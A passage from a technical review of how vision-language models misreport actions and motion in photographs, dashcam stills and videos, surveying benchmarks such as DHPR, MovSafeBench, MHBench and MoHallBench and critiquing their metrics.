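On average, between a fifth and a quarter of the actions the models chose were wrong. Choosing all four options every time would give a precision of about 46%, so the models were clearly using some information. Newer versions were not much more precise. Precision fell slightly from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL at the 7-billion-parameter size. It rose by about four points from InternVL2.5 to InternVL3, but the larger change was that the newer models missed fewer actions.

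Here precision is higher than recall, the reverse of the pattern in *Verb Mirage*. The question format probably explains much of the difference. A yes-or-no question suggests one action, and the model may simply agree, whereas with a list it can choose the most obvious action and ignore the rest. Speed estimates changed with the question format in a similar way. Like the list, a request for a free caption doesn't single out one verb, but it also gives the model no alternatives to compare.

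Lei and colleagues examined 200 questions that a specialised program answered correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not, excluding cases where the model failed to find the person. In 54%, the model left out one of several correct actions, and in 16% it gave the person an action that someone nearby was performing. Only 8% (16 cases) were hallucinated actions, such as hopping on the elephant. These percentages describe a selected set of failures, so they do not measure how often the model hallucinates across all images. Confusing one subject's action with another's would also be easy in traffic, where a model could see brake lights in the next lane and write that the car ahead is braking.

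A result from October 2026 suggests that newer models can identify actions better than their direct descriptions of a picture indicate. In *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on the full HICO-DET test set. The model scored 15.6% mAP when it listed the interactions directly. Its score rose to 31.5%, without further training, when it first located the people and objects and then labelled each possible action between them as true, false or unknown.

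More attempts alone did not have the same effect. Eight independent lists per image scored 19.8%, well below the 33.2% of the researchers' complete system. But the gain does not mean that hallucination halved, because going through every possible action also helps the model find real ones it would have left out, and the probability it gives to "true" ranks the actions better, which raises mAP. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of letting the model answer "unknown".

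Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10.5% on the same dataset in *HOI-R1*, also without extra training. The newer model's 15.6% is an improvement, though the prompts and model sizes differ, and better bounding boxes could account for some of the gain. The problem has probably shrunk somewhat, but these tests don't show by how much, and none of them covered the strongest commercial models of late 2026. As recently as July 2026, Qin, Li and colleagues wrote in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* that research on reducing hallucination had focused mainly on objects.

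## Predicting hazards from one dashcam image

To give a useful warning about a pedestrian, a system has to infer more than the photograph shows. Suppose a driver takes 1 s to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m before the brakes come on and another 14 m before it stops. If a pedestrian 20 m ahead already has a foot on the road, a warning from a system that describes only what the frame shows will come too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

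Research on accident anticipation rewards early guesses. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) defines the aim as catching as many coming accidents as possible, as early as possible, while keeping false alarms within an acceptable limit. COOOL, a collection of about 200 dashcam videos with unusual hazards, marks when each hazard becomes visible and when it starts to endanger the car. A warning is most useful between those two moments. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog being walked on the pavement that later runs into the road.

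A still image can contain an early cue to a hazard that motion data would miss. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-Modal AI for Driving Hazard Prediction* (Charoenpitaks, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a taxi driving ahead of the camera car while a pedestrian signals with one hand. The taxi may stop abruptly to pick the pedestrian up. A program that only extrapolated from the taxi's past path would predict that it would keep going, but anyone who knows that taxis stop for people who hail them can see the risk in one frame.

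### Three sentences about one pedestrian

In an invented frame, a pedestrian is at the edge of the pavement, facing the road, with both feet on the kerb.

| Sentence | Status | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "A pedestrian stands at the kerb" | Observation | The frame, if "stands" describes posture |
| "The pedestrian may step out" | Labelled prediction | How often pedestrians step out in similar scenes |
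| "The pedestrian is stepping out" | Unsupported claim | A later frame |

If the frame showed a foot in the air over the road, it would support "is stepping out" quite well. With both feet on the kerb, the sentence presents a guess about the next second as something visible in the frame. The word "may" marks it as a guess, much as the labels in VisualCOMET mark a statement about intent as an inference.

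"May" has a weakness of its own, which is that nearly every pedestrian near a road may step out. Instructing a model to hedge is therefore not enough to make its warnings useful. It also has to warn about some pedestrians and not others. Let *p* be the chance that this one steps out, *F* the cost of a false warning and *M* the cost of a missed one. If a warning always prevents the accident, warning costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and silence costs *pM*, so warning is better when

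*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever *p*, the probability that the pedestrian is stepping out, is above 1%. At 2%, the severity of a miss justifies a warning, but the statement "the pedestrian is stepping out" would still be false 98 times in 100. The wording also affects how the driver responds. A driver who reads "may step out" can ease off the accelerator, while one who reads "is stepping out" would need to make an emergency stop.

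### DHPR: hazards that people imagined

Charoenpitaks and colleagues built the DHPR (Driving Hazard Prediction and Reasoning) dataset for this task. It has 14,975 dashcam stills from two existing collections, BDD100K and EuroCity Persons, with 1,000 set aside for validation and 1,000 for testing. Real accidents are too rare to photograph in such numbers, so crowdworkers who had passed an exam imagined accidents for the stills.

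The workers began by discarding clearly safe images and choosing the car's most plausible speed from 10, 30 or "50+" km/h. For each of the 54,358 images left, a worker judged whether the car could have an accident within a few seconds at 1.5 times that speed. This reduced the set to 20,791. Workers then drew boxes around up to three people or things involved and explained in at least five words how the accident would happen. Finally, the most qualified workers removed explanations they found implausible.

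The speed in DHPR is therefore a guess from a single frame, and nobody checked it against a speedometer. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra 50% matters a lot. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, a car needs 28 m to stop from 50 km/h but 52 m from 75 km/h. If a stationary car were 40 m ahead, the driver could stop in time at the original speed but would hit it at the raised one. Charoenpitaks and colleagues raised the speed because no accident had followed any of the images, and they wanted to help workers judge the risks and imagine realistic accidents. They call the hazards hypothesised.

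Every image comes with a speed, but of the models tested, only GPT-4 Vision (GPT-4V) received it, as part of its prompt. GPT-4V had no training on DHPR. The other models were trained on the dataset but had to predict the hazards from the image and boxes alone. The missing speed could matter a good deal, since 413 of the 1,000 test hazards belong to a category called "speeding and braking", which mostly leads to rear-end collisions. Another 305 involve merging, and only 84 involve pedestrians.

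In one task, the model ranked 100 hazard explanations by how well they fitted an image. The researchers' own model put the right one first 26.3% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In the other task, models wrote the explanation themselves. The researchers measured how much wording it shared with the worker's text and had GPT-4 rate how similar the two were in meaning, from 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU-4 (shared wording) | GPT-4 rating |
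|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 12.6 | 39.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 18.7 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4V, untrained, with speed | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| The researchers' model | 16.9 | 58.5 |

GPT-4V's explanations shared almost no wording with the workers' but were fairly close in meaning. They tended to be longer than the workers', which lowers BLEU.

These scores are a poor measure of unsupported claims. The GPT-4 rating deliberately does not penalise content missing from the worker's text, so a model can add that the car ahead is braking without lowering its score. Every test image also contains a hazard, and the models receive boxes around the things that cause it, so the test would not penalise a model for predicting an accident in every photograph.

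Models can also be judged on whether they report motion that a single frame can't confirm. In one example, Charoenpitaks and colleagues fault their model for missing that a bus "is in the process of changing lanes" and has made another vehicle stop. A bus at an angle across a lane line might be changing lanes or stuck there.

### From possible danger to present danger

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish possible dangers from present ones. They collected a dataset of 500 stills of roads in Bangladesh and labelled the risk as latent in 404 (for instance, a pedestrian partly hidden behind a vehicle), immediate in 41 and absent in 55. They prompted three VLMs to rely only on visible evidence and to choose "latent", "immediate", "both" or "none".

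| Answers from | Correct timing (%) |
|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 1.6 |
| Always "immediate" | 8.2 |
| Always "latent" | 80.8 |

MiniCPM's output was "both" for 283 images and "immediate" for the other 217, so it labelled every image as showing an immediate danger, including the 55 in which the annotators found no major hazard. This resembles turning "may step out" into "is stepping out", but a risk can call for action now even if nothing is moving yet.

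The labels are also judgements. One undergraduate labelled each image and two reviewers checked the label. Al Maruf and colleagues point out that the same picture could have different right answers depending on the actual speeds and movements. A looser understanding of "immediate" could explain some of the models' errors, but not why MiniCPM never chose "none".

The models reported danger everywhere but were poor at spotting serious danger. Of the 58 images that the annotators rated as high severity, InternVL3 gave that rating to none, Qwen2.5-VL to three and MiniCPM to 13.

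### A moving hazard in an edited photograph

MovSafeBench, from January 2026, tries to test how well models understand motion using only still images. In *Towards Safer Mobile Agents*, Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto (2026) used image-editing models to insert people, animals and objects into 400 photographs, half from DriveBench and half from a test for mobile robots. This produced 7,254 images. For each one, a VLM must decide whether it is safe to go left, right or straight on.

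The images are still, so the only sign of motion is the direction the inserted figure faces. The editing model places a figure, such as a fox, in the middle third of the image, facing left if the correct answer is "right" and right if it is "left", because the vehicle should pass behind the fox rather than in front of it. Another VLM then checks that the fox is complete and faces the intended way.

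The image shows which way the fox is facing but not whether it is walking. If the fox is standing still, it makes neither side safer than the other. Taniguchi and colleagues took the correct answer from the steering recorded in the original datasets and chose the fox's direction to match. To infer that answer from the image, a viewer has to assume that animals move in the direction they face.

People evidently make that assumption. They agreed with the key 87.8% of the time on the motion images, compared with 61.1% on the unedited photographs, which often gave no visible reason to prefer one direction. The assumption is a sensible basis for choosing a path, because that choice needs only a prediction about the fox. But their agreement doesn't establish that the fox is moving, so a caption describing it as moving would still be unsupported.

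| Images | Number | People (%) | Average of seven VLMs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 400 | 61.1 | 55.6 |
| Static: figures facing the camera block the wrong directions | 3,093 | 86.1 | 45.1 |
| Motion: a figure in the centre faces left or right | 981 | 87.8 | 24.8 |
| Intrusion: a figure enters from the edge of the frame | 1,999 | 77.8 | 46.4 |
| Distance: the safe direction has a figure far away | 1,181 | 72.8 | 37.3 |

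The VLMs did worst on the motion images. They averaged 24.8%, which is 30.8 points below their score on the unedited images and lower than the 33.3% that random guessing would give. Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that VLMs struggle to infer which way things are moving. But "straight" is never the right answer to a motion question, so a model that tends to answer "straight" would score very badly even if it identified the fox's direction perfectly. LLaVA-NeXT 13B fits this description, scoring 62.1% on the static images and 2.0% on the motion images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, scored higher on the motion images (55.8%) than on any others.

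A fairer test would show each scene twice, with the fox facing left in one version and right in the other, and count how often the model's answer changed sides.

### What extra frames bought

If a still image leaves so much uncertain, a few earlier frames should help a model describe a risk. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared single-frame and multi-frame input on DRAMA, a set of 17,785 two-second driving clips with boxes around the main hazard. The researchers added written descriptions of the hazard, the camera car's inferred intention (such as "slowing down") and a safe response. The full system takes five frames at low resolution and the last one again at high resolution, while the single-frame version takes only the high-resolution image.

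| Measure | One frame | Five frames |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (agreement with the human description) | 246.7 | 277.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 55.2 | 60.3 |
| Overlap with the correct box (%) | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Overlap, small objects only (%) | 29.8 | 31.0 |

The extra frames raised the descriptions' CIDEr score by about 12% but barely changed where the system located the hazard. This makes sense because the last frame already shows where things are, while the descriptions include what the camera car is doing. Without separate scores for hazards and intentions, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better motion claims. The single-frame version also lacks a branch of the network. Feeding the full system five copies of the last frame would have separated the effect of the extra frames from that of the branch.

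More frames can help a model judge the camera car's motion much more than the motion of other vehicles. In *TB-Bench*, increasing the input from two frames to eight raised the accuracy of a small model trained on traffic behaviour from 67.2% to 81.2% on questions about the camera car's turns, but only from 67.2% to 68.8% on questions about other vehicles' lane changes. Most hazards in DHPR depend on what another road user does next, so judging the camera car's motion better would solve only part of the problem.

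Even with five frames, UniDrive sometimes chose the wrong hazard. In one scene, it warned about a pedestrian walking along the pavement, but the annotators had marked a car stopped at the roadside that narrowed the road ahead. In another, it described a large parked vehicle and missed a pedestrian in the camera car's lane. Gao and colleagues suspect that the system favours moving, large or close objects over those that matter most to the car's path.

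Extra frames helped even less in a simpler system that scores accident risk without task-specific training. In *Reading Risk*, Avena, Couto and Costa used MobileCLIP, a small model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each dashcam frame with descriptions of safe driving, mildly risky driving and accidents. They converted the similarities to probabilities that sum to 1, then added the probabilities for the accident descriptions to get the frame's risk score.

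The test set has 165 clips that end in an accident and 301 that do not, so a random ranking would have an average precision (AP) of about 35%. The warning time is an average over the accidents the system caught.

| Method | AP (%) | Warning time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 48.6 | 2.40 |
| Running average of the image features | 50.9 | 2.31 |
| Average of recent similarities | 49.7 | 2.52 |
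| Weighted average of recent image features | 49.9 | 2.49 |
| DSTA, trained on accident videos | 56.1 | 3.66 |

Single frames were enough to give a warning 2.4 s ahead. A car at 50 km/h covers 33 m in that time, slightly more than its stopping distance. This supports the case for predicting hazards from stills, although a low alarm threshold also lengthens the warning time. A system that sounded an alarm at the start of every clip would warn about 4.5 s ahead.

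Averaging over time raised AP by at most 2.3 points and lengthened warning time by at most 0.12 s, and no version achieved both gains. Avena and colleagues attribute the higher AP to less noise from things like glare and blur. Averaging can do little more than reduce noise. The plain average of recent similarities, for instance, would be the same if the frames came in reverse order, with the car ahead receding instead of getting closer.

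### False warnings against missed ones

AP and warning time don't measure how often a system would alert a driver for no reason. Greer and colleagues measured this with CLIP, an older relative of MobileCLIP, by scoring frames from the COOOL videos and from ordinary drives. One version raised an alarm if a frame matched a general description of a hazard or any of seven descriptions of specific hazards, such as an animal or debris. A stricter version raised an alarm only if the frame matched the general description and at least one of the specific ones.

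*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* reports similar figures for still images, though from building sites. Its test uses 355 image pairs, each showing a worker inside an excavator's operating zone in one image and outside it in the other.

| System and test | Hazards caught (%) | Safe cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, any description, driving clips | 99 | 66 |
| CLIP, two descriptions, driving clips | 92 | 30 |
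| Qwen2.5-VL, building-site stills | 84.5 | 74.1 |
| InternVL3.5, building-site stills | 100 | 100 |

The high catch rates mean little on their own, because a model can achieve them by flagging almost every image. InternVL3.5 called all 710 images hazardous, so its answers didn't distinguish dangerous images from safe ones. Qwen2.5-VL flagged the dangerous image only about 10 points more often than the safe one, and it got both images right in just 47 of the 355 pairs. Its false alarm rate was 77.5% in the quarter of safe images with the worker closest to the machine, and it fell only to 66.3% in the quarter with the worker furthest away. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) attributes the errors to a learned association of workers and excavators with accidents. Distance is visible in a still, so missing motion can't be the whole explanation for false warnings.

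The CLIP figures, by contrast, probably overstate how well hazards were detected. An alarm at any point in a hazardous clip counted as a detection, even if something harmless set it off. Since 66% of ordinary clips also had false alarms, some of these detections were probably luck.

Hazards are also much rarer on real roads than in these tests. If 1 clip in 100 contained a hazard, then in 10,000 clips the more sensitive CLIP system would catch 99 of the 100 hazards and raise 6,534 false alarms. The stricter one would catch 92 and raise 2,970. Only 1.5% of the first system's alarms would be real, and 3% of the second's. The stricter system would miss seven more hazards but raise 3,564 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice unless one miss is worse than about 500 false alarms.

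A miss may well be that much worse than a false alarm when the system only shows a message on a screen, but a false alarm is more serious when the car brakes by itself. Greer and colleagues warn that a planner that gives too much weight to words like "stop" can brake unnecessarily and risk a rear-end collision, or stay still and block a junction.

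## Motion errors when the model is given video

Models still misdescribe motion when they are given video, so missing frames are not the whole problem. A video model usually works from a sample of the clip's frames, often between 8 and 32, which is enough to tell whether a book is opening or a car is driving backwards. Video makes false motion claims easier to count, because the other frames can show that they are false.

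### Opening a book or closing it

Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MHBench*, introduced the term "motion hallucination" for cases where a video model gets an action wrong because it has not properly perceived how the scene changes. They started with 100 clips of single actions, such as someone opening a book, and made two altered versions of each. One ran backwards, so that the book closed, and one repeated a single frame, so that nothing moved. They asked 11 video models whether each version showed the original action. The correct answers are yes for the original clip and no for the two altered versions. No model got all three right for any of the 100 clips.

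The full benchmark has 1,200 clips covering 20 pairs of opposite actions, such as rolling and unrolling paper. For each pair there are 20 clips of the action, 20 of its opposite, and 20 in which the right objects appear but nobody completes either action. Each clip has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and the model must get both right. A model that guessed randomly would do so 25% of the time, and one that always answered "yes" would never do so.

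Eight of the 11 models scored below 25%. VideoLaVIT answered "yes" almost every time and got no pairs right. MiniGPT4-Video had the best score, 33.5%, and tended to answer "no". Kong and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on what the objects look like, much as other models did with verbs in photographs. All 11 are small models from 2024 or earlier.

Their remedy, Motion Contrastive Decoding, uses the fact that a reversed clip contains the same objects. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score. The method calculates the scores for the clip played forwards and backwards, then combines them:

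combined score = (1 + α/2) × forward score − (α/2) × backward score

Kong and colleagues set α to 20. Suppose the objects contribute *s* to the score for "opening", while the direction of motion adds *m* when the clip runs forwards and subtracts *m* when it runs backwards. The combined score is then

11(*s* + *m*) − 10(*s* − *m*) = *s* + 21*m*

Motion counts 21 times as much as before, with the weight of objects unchanged. Since such a large factor worked best, the models probably had only a weak signal about motion originally.

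| Model | Both answers right, before → after (%) | Macro-F1 with three options, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 7.5 → 10.4 | 30.8 → 33.9 |
| VideoChat2 | 31.5 → 29.2 | 34.9 → 40.9 |
| VideoChat2-Mistral | 19.4 → 36.3 | 50.1 → 65.2 |

The large gain for VideoChat2-Mistral is probably slightly inflated, because Kong and colleagues tuned α on that model. The method also cannot help with a photograph, which is the same forwards and backwards, so *m* is zero and the formula returns the original score.

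### An ending that the clip leaves out

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why models report actions that are absent from a video. The study tested ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11,306 clips of people. In some clips, the object, the place or a neighbouring action suggested something the person did not do. In others, the person did something that resembled the absent action. The rest stopped just before a predictable ending, such as a long jumper's landing, and the paper calls errors on these clips "sequential inference hallucination".

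For each action absent from a video, a model had to answer correctly both whether the video showed the action and whether it showed no one doing it.

| What suggests the absent action | Best score among the ten models (%) |
|---|---|
| The place | 63.1 |
| An action with a similar purpose | 39.3 |
| The object | 36.8 |
| A similar-looking action | 36.2 |
| The action that usually comes before or after | 34.8 |
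| The start of the same action | 29.1 |

Models did worst when the clip showed the start of the action but not the ending. InternVL3 was right 99.8% of the time when the clip included the ending, but only 5.6% of the time when it didn't.

Chen and colleagues also tested free captions, which makes their study relevant to captions of driving stills. They asked the models to describe the sequence of actions in each shortened clip, then counted the descriptions that included the missing ending. The rate was over 50% for seven of the ten models and reached 66.8% for Qwen2-VL. The clips were meant to elicit this error, so the rate for ordinary videos is presumably lower.

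Tarsier2 included the missing ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions, but it answered incorrectly about 70% of the time when asked directly about the ending. A direct question can therefore produce many false claims that the model would not make in a caption.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues cut diving videos at different points and asked Qwen3-VL whether the diver entered the water, and the correct answer was always no.

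| Share of the dive shown (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80.4 |
| 20 | 54.2 |
| 30 | 27.6 |
| 40 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 5.9 |
| 70 | 0.5 |

Here, showing more of the motion made the answers worse. A diver in mid-air will certainly enter the water, so the model's answer would be a good prediction, but it is false as a report of what the clip shows. A model could make the same mistake by writing that a car stops at a red light when the clip shows it only slowing down on the way there.

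The study also suggests which verbs a model is most likely to accept wrongly. The more often an action went with an object in the source videos, the worse Qwen3-VL was at rejecting that action when it was absent. Among these frequent actions, it correctly rejected 67.3% of those that were specific to the object but only 30.3% of the least specific ones, such as "pick up", which fit almost any object. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more specific verb needs stronger visual confirmation. In road captions, "moving" may be a similarly easy verb to add without evidence, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it covers only human actions.

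A model can also describe the usual course of events when the video shows the opposite. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video of a burning candle played backwards. The wax rises and the candle grows back, but the model describes a candle melting.

The same study, led from the University of Illinois, tested whether models detected changes made to home videos. Some changes were spatial, such as an inserted object or a different colour, and others were temporal, such as shuffled frames or a cut of more than 8 seconds.

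| | Spatial changes noticed (%) | Temporal changes noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 |

The larger Qwen model detected far more of the spatial changes but no more of the temporal ones. Cuts may be an unfair test if the model receives only one frame every few seconds, since those frames already have gaps between them. But shuffled frames should still be detectable.

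Sethuraman and colleagues also removed whole steps from videos and presented the edited videos as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence of actions from a list 70% of the time, but only 38% of its written summaries were accurate, compared with 78% for people. Unlike Tarsier2, Gemini did worse when writing its own description than when answering a set question.

### Speeding up or slowing down

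Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence from driving in *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*. They arranged three, six or nine frames, taken half a second apart, in a grid and asked six models whether the camera car was accelerating or decelerating. The clips came from real drives and from a simulator built on nuScenes. The models scored between 45% and 56%, where chance is 50%. The prompt told them to guess even if they were unsure, so they could not properly decline to answer.

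When asked whether the car was going forwards or backwards, GPT-4V said "forward" every time. In a later test, the car reversed away from a barrier placed in a simulated scene. GPT-4V correctly wrote that the barrier was getting further away, but still guessed that the car was moving forward. GPT-4V is now well out of date.

Newer results are not much better on acceleration. Brusnicki and colleagues asked their models seven questions about each sequence from the CoVLA driving dataset. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, averaged 57%, while the best of eight people scored 65%. Acceleration was the hardest category, with F1 scores of 0.07 to 0.25 for the models and 0.27 to 0.40 for the people.

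The labels may partly explain why people scored low. Brusnicki and colleagues derived them from the dataset's captions, not from speed records. The caption "The ego vehicle is moving straight at a high speed" became "no acceleration", although a car moving at high speed can be speeding up or slowing down. If the car was slowing gently, a person or model that noticed would lose the point.

Accuracy also varied with the timing of the frames. With four frames, it averaged 59.2% over the seven questions when the frames were 1 s apart and 50.7% when they were 0.2 s apart. Moving objects travel farther between frames when the interval is longer, which may explain the difference, though not all seven questions were about motion.

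GPT-4o often declined to answer by choosing "none of the above", and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 90% of the questions, so Brusnicki and colleagues excluded Gemini. They blame safety filters. But some of their tests used only one frame, and declining would often be the right answer to a question about acceleration in that case.

Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Temporal Gap*, avoided uncertain labels by using the CARLA driving simulator. They made 200 clips for each of six motions: forwards, backwards, left, right, accelerating and decelerating. Each clip showed the car from outside, with a stationary object for reference. Six open video models then chose between two opposite motions.

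All six said "forward" for every clip, including the 200 in which the car drove backwards. They also had strong preferences when choosing between accelerating and decelerating, though not all in the same direction:

| Model | Accelerating clips right (%) | Decelerating clips right (%) | Both, with example clips (%) | Both, after fine-tuning (%) | Both, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | – | 82.5 | 66.3 |
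| Qwen2-VL | 27.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 99.5 | 3.5 | 51.3 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.0 | 13.0 | 77.1 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 98.5 | 10.5 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Four of the six models almost always said "accelerating". This does not fit a general tendency to claim that cars are braking.

Better prompts helped only in some cases. Showing Qwen3-VL one labelled example of each motion raised its accuracy on acceleration from 56.0% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on forwards and backwards motion stayed at about 50%. Explaining how to reason from the reference object, for instance that it is getting closer if it looks larger, lowered accuracy on acceleration to 68.8%. Drawing a box around the object made little difference for most models.

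Light fine-tuning worked far better. Sreeram and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on 320 clips for each pair of motions and tested the models on the other 80. Five of the six models scored at least 97.5% on acceleration, and all six scored 100% on forward versus backward motion. Simple classifiers trained on the models' visual features, taken before the language model processed them, also did well.

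However, the researchers did not repeat these tests with single frames or shuffled frames. They acknowledge that the trained models and classifiers could be using the car's appearance in individual frames. If the simulator showed the car's brake or reversing lights, for example, one frame might be enough to get the right answer. The results therefore show that the models can learn to label these clips, but not that they do so by comparing frames.

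The models showed the same biases on a small set of 60 real clips filmed from inside a car, again answering "forward" throughout. This makes it less likely that the untrained models failed only because the simulated pictures looked unusual.

### Motion never encoded and motion overridden

As with errors about speed, a model that describes a reversing car as moving "forward" may have failed to encode the motion, or it may have encoded it but answered based on how cars usually move. The scores from MHBench, MoHallBench and Brusnicki and colleagues don't show which occurred, although the success of Motion Contrastive Decoding suggests that at least one MHBench model had encoded some motion.

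Sethuraman and colleagues used linear probes to look for the point where Qwen models lose motion information. They trained one probe to classify videos as running forwards or backwards, and another to classify camera movements as a zoom in, zoom out, pan left or pan right.

| Part of the model | Forwards or backwards (%) | Camera movement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Early layers of the language model | 66.2–67.9 | 32–37 |
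| Late layers of the language model | 51.4–53.0 | 32–37 |
| Chance | 50 | 25 |

The direction of the video was fairly easy to recover at first but almost unrecoverable by the late layers. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model's priors about how events unfold override this information. Camera movement was barely recoverable even from the vision encoder, so they conclude that the model never properly encoded it.

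The encoder's design may be one reason for these errors. Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames in pairs, and Sethuraman and colleagues found that it applies almost identical filters to both frames. If an object is at x₁ in one frame and x₂ in the next, this amounts to keeping the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and losing most of the difference, x₂ − x₁, which shows speed. The language model can still compare one pair with another, but it no longer has the finest detail about movement.

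The models identified only 10% to 20% of camera movements, compared with 98% for people. In real driving clips, their F1 scores for detecting lane changes were between 14% and 31%, mostly because they said the car had stayed in its lane when it had changed lanes. Expectation may also have contributed, since cars usually stay in their lane.

There are reasons to doubt both conclusions. A probe can miss information that the features contain. A classifier that Sreeram and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-VL's merged visual features could tell forwards from backwards 97.5% of the time, but a version that first averaged the features scored 50%. The 39.3% for camera movement could therefore be partly due to a weakness of the probe.

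It is also hard to prove that expectation removes information from the late layers, since a language model may drop details it does not need for its next word. GPT-4V's answer about the barrier is clearer evidence of expectation overriding observation, because the model wrote down the correct observation and then contradicted it, but this is a single example from an old model.

Sethuraman and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that text can override video. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities when it received a real video and when it received a blank one. With a neutral question, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 4.27. When the question described a recipe and then asked for the last action in the video, the divergence fell to 0.48. The model could take a plausible answer from the question, and the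 video hardly affected its predictions. Asking why the car ahead is braking might have a similar effect, though none of these studies tested that.

The probes on nuScenes add an example of each failure. The models encoded much more about the ego vehicle's speed than they reported, but they seem mostly not to have encoded the speed of other vehicles. But recovering speed with a probe is not enough to show that a model has recognised braking, because braking also depends on the order of the frames.

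Both failures differ from errors on photographs, which usually contain no motion to encode. But if a model can follow expectation even when video frames contradict it, it is not surprising that it often does so when there are no such frames. Adding video supplies the missing motion information, but the model can still make false motion claims by relying on expectation.

### Current frontier models

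Most of these tests used small open models. *ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,340 two-choice questions about videos. The researchers removed questions that could easily be answered from a single frame or by common sense. Two of the 15 tasks use driving videos from the Waymo Open Dataset. In one, the model must judge whether a marked vehicle is really moving, and in the other, which of two vehicles is faster.

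| | All tasks (%) | Is it moving? (%) | Which is faster? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 62.0 | 57.1 | 75.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro, thinking mode | 60.1 | 63.4 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking mode | 54.7 | 65.2 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6 | 45.5 | 52.4 |
| Most common answer every time | 57.9 | 64.3 | 59.5 |

Only three of the models tested did better overall than always giving the most common answer. GPT-5.4 and Seed-2.0-Pro clearly had some ability to compare the speeds of two vehicles. But the most basic motion claim in a caption is whether a vehicle is moving at all. On the 112 questions about this, the best model scored 68.8%, only five correct answers (4.5 points) more than always giving the most common answer.

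Li, Liu and colleagues also varied what Gemini 3.1 Pro received. Overall, it scored 47.0% with only the text of the question, 51.7% with the last frame and 53.6% with the whole video. The last-frame score is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that one frame could answer. Even so, the rest of the video added a surprisingly small 1.9 percentage points.

The benefit of video also depended on the task. On questions about where things were relative to a moving camera, the whole video raised the score from 54.2% to 72.5%. On questions about whether a vehicle was moving, the score was 48.2% with the last frame and 45.5% with the video, which is no real difference. The effect of extra frames also varied by task in TB-Bench.

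Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, reached a similar conclusion using more than 3,300 questions with numerical answers about physical events in videos. They found that VLMs rely more on remembered knowledge of the world than on the video and text they receive. For a road scene, a model might give a typical speed for a car instead of the speed in the clip.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since the ViSTR-Bench tests, and results from November 2026 suggest that these models handle simple visual questions much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

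Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, some of which involve tracking. The examples that Kelly and colleagues print are tasks on still pictures, such as counting the mugs with no steam rising from them. The ViSTR-Bench scores may be too low for today's best models, but the amount is unknown because a model that has become reliable at counting mugs could still be poor at telling whether a car is moving.

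## Checking captions claim by claim

The measured rate of unsupported motion claims depends partly on what counts as an error. Suppose a model gives the caption "we are driving" to every nuScenes frame that Winter and colleagues sorted. Someone with the speed records would find errors in 16.6% of the captions, because the car was standing still in that share of the frames. Someone with only the pictures would reject nearly every caption of a sharp frame if they counted any claim the picture doesn't confirm as an error, but would find almost no errors if they counted only claims the picture contradicts.

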